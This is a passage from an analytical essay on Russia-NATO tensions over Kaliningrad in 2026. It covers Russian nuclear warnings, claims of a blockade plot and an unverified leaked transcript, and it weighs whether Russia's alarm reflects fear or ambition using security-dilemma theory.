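By the end of the month, Russian diplomats were warning that Russia could use its whole arsenal, including nuclear weapons, against an attempt to blockade Kaliningrad. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the Kremlin called the warning a message to "hotheads" in Europe. According to Sputnik, Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, said on 1 October that NATO's exercises near Kaliningrad were a direct threat of force and not defensive at all.

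Polyansky went further in late November, claiming that a German-led exercise called Freedom Shield 2026 was part of preparations to seize Kaliningrad (Lemon, 2026, *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO*). The Lithuanian military said the exercise was meant to improve readiness, planning and cooperation among allies. Polyansky also accused NATO countries of direct involvement in attacks on Russian ships in the Baltic. President Zelensky confirmed that Ukraine had attacked the cargo ship Sparta II with drones on 21 November.

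On 3 December Russia's defense ministry said that European governments, led by Britain and France, were discussing a blockade and possible annexation of Kaliningrad. It claimed they planned to isolate the territory by early 2027 with Ukrainian air and sea drones. The ministry cited only unnamed foreign media as evidence, according to IANS's *Russia alleges UK-led plot to blockade Kaliningrad, warns of 'decisive' response* (2026).

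Russian media were circulating what they called a leaked transcript of a conversation between the French president and the British prime minister about a plan to blockade Russia's Kaliningrad region. Nobody has verified the transcript, according to Xinhua's *Russia warns against blockade of Kaliningrad region* (2026). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov warned that carrying out such plans could lead to catastrophe.

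#### Labels, capabilities and Russia's own conduct

NATO calls itself a defensive alliance. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* argues that this is unlikely to reassure Russia even if it is true. A Russian officer, for example, would plan against the ability Donahue described in his speech and pay little attention to the word "deterrence" in the project's name.

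It is much harder to tell whether Russia is actually afraid. A government planning an attack has as much reason to complain about its neighbors' exercises as a frightened one. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although Ukraine had no means of conquering it and did not belong to NATO. The Week's *Kaliningrad* (2026) describes the territory as a base that Russia increasingly uses for hybrid attacks (hostile acts short of open war) against NATO and EU countries. In November 2026, three Russian missiles landed in Poland, according to Polish prosecutors.

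Russia's deployments may be better evidence than its speeches. If Sikorski was right that it had left Kaliningrad almost without troops, its leaders probably did not expect an invasion soon. But they may have been relying on nuclear weapons to protect the territory, or needed the soldiers in Ukraine.

Analysts outside Russia do not treat the danger as settled either. Rice (2026), in *Putin is escalating against NATO but a Baltic incursion remains unlikely*, thinks an attack on the Baltic states is unlikely despite growing Russian aggression short of war. Chatham House's *Russia’s Kaliningrad threats show the value of Baltic preparedness* (2026) advises taking the nuclear warnings seriously, and the threat of hybrid attacks and incursions just as seriously.

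Jervis adds a third possibility besides fear and ambition, a state so insecure that no reasonable step by others could reassure it. He argues that conciliating such a state would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. Russia might be frightened in the ordinary way, impossible to reassure, or expansionist, and the quarrel over Kaliningrad is consistent with all three.

The quarrel also doesn't test non-offensive defense, because NATO has never tried it there. NATO could test it by basing the launchers that can reach Kaliningrad well back from the border in peacetime and watching whether Russia changed its deployments and exercises. But Poland and the Baltic states would bear the risk that the launchers would come back too late. Montgomery expects a convincing gesture to involve this kind of vulnerability.
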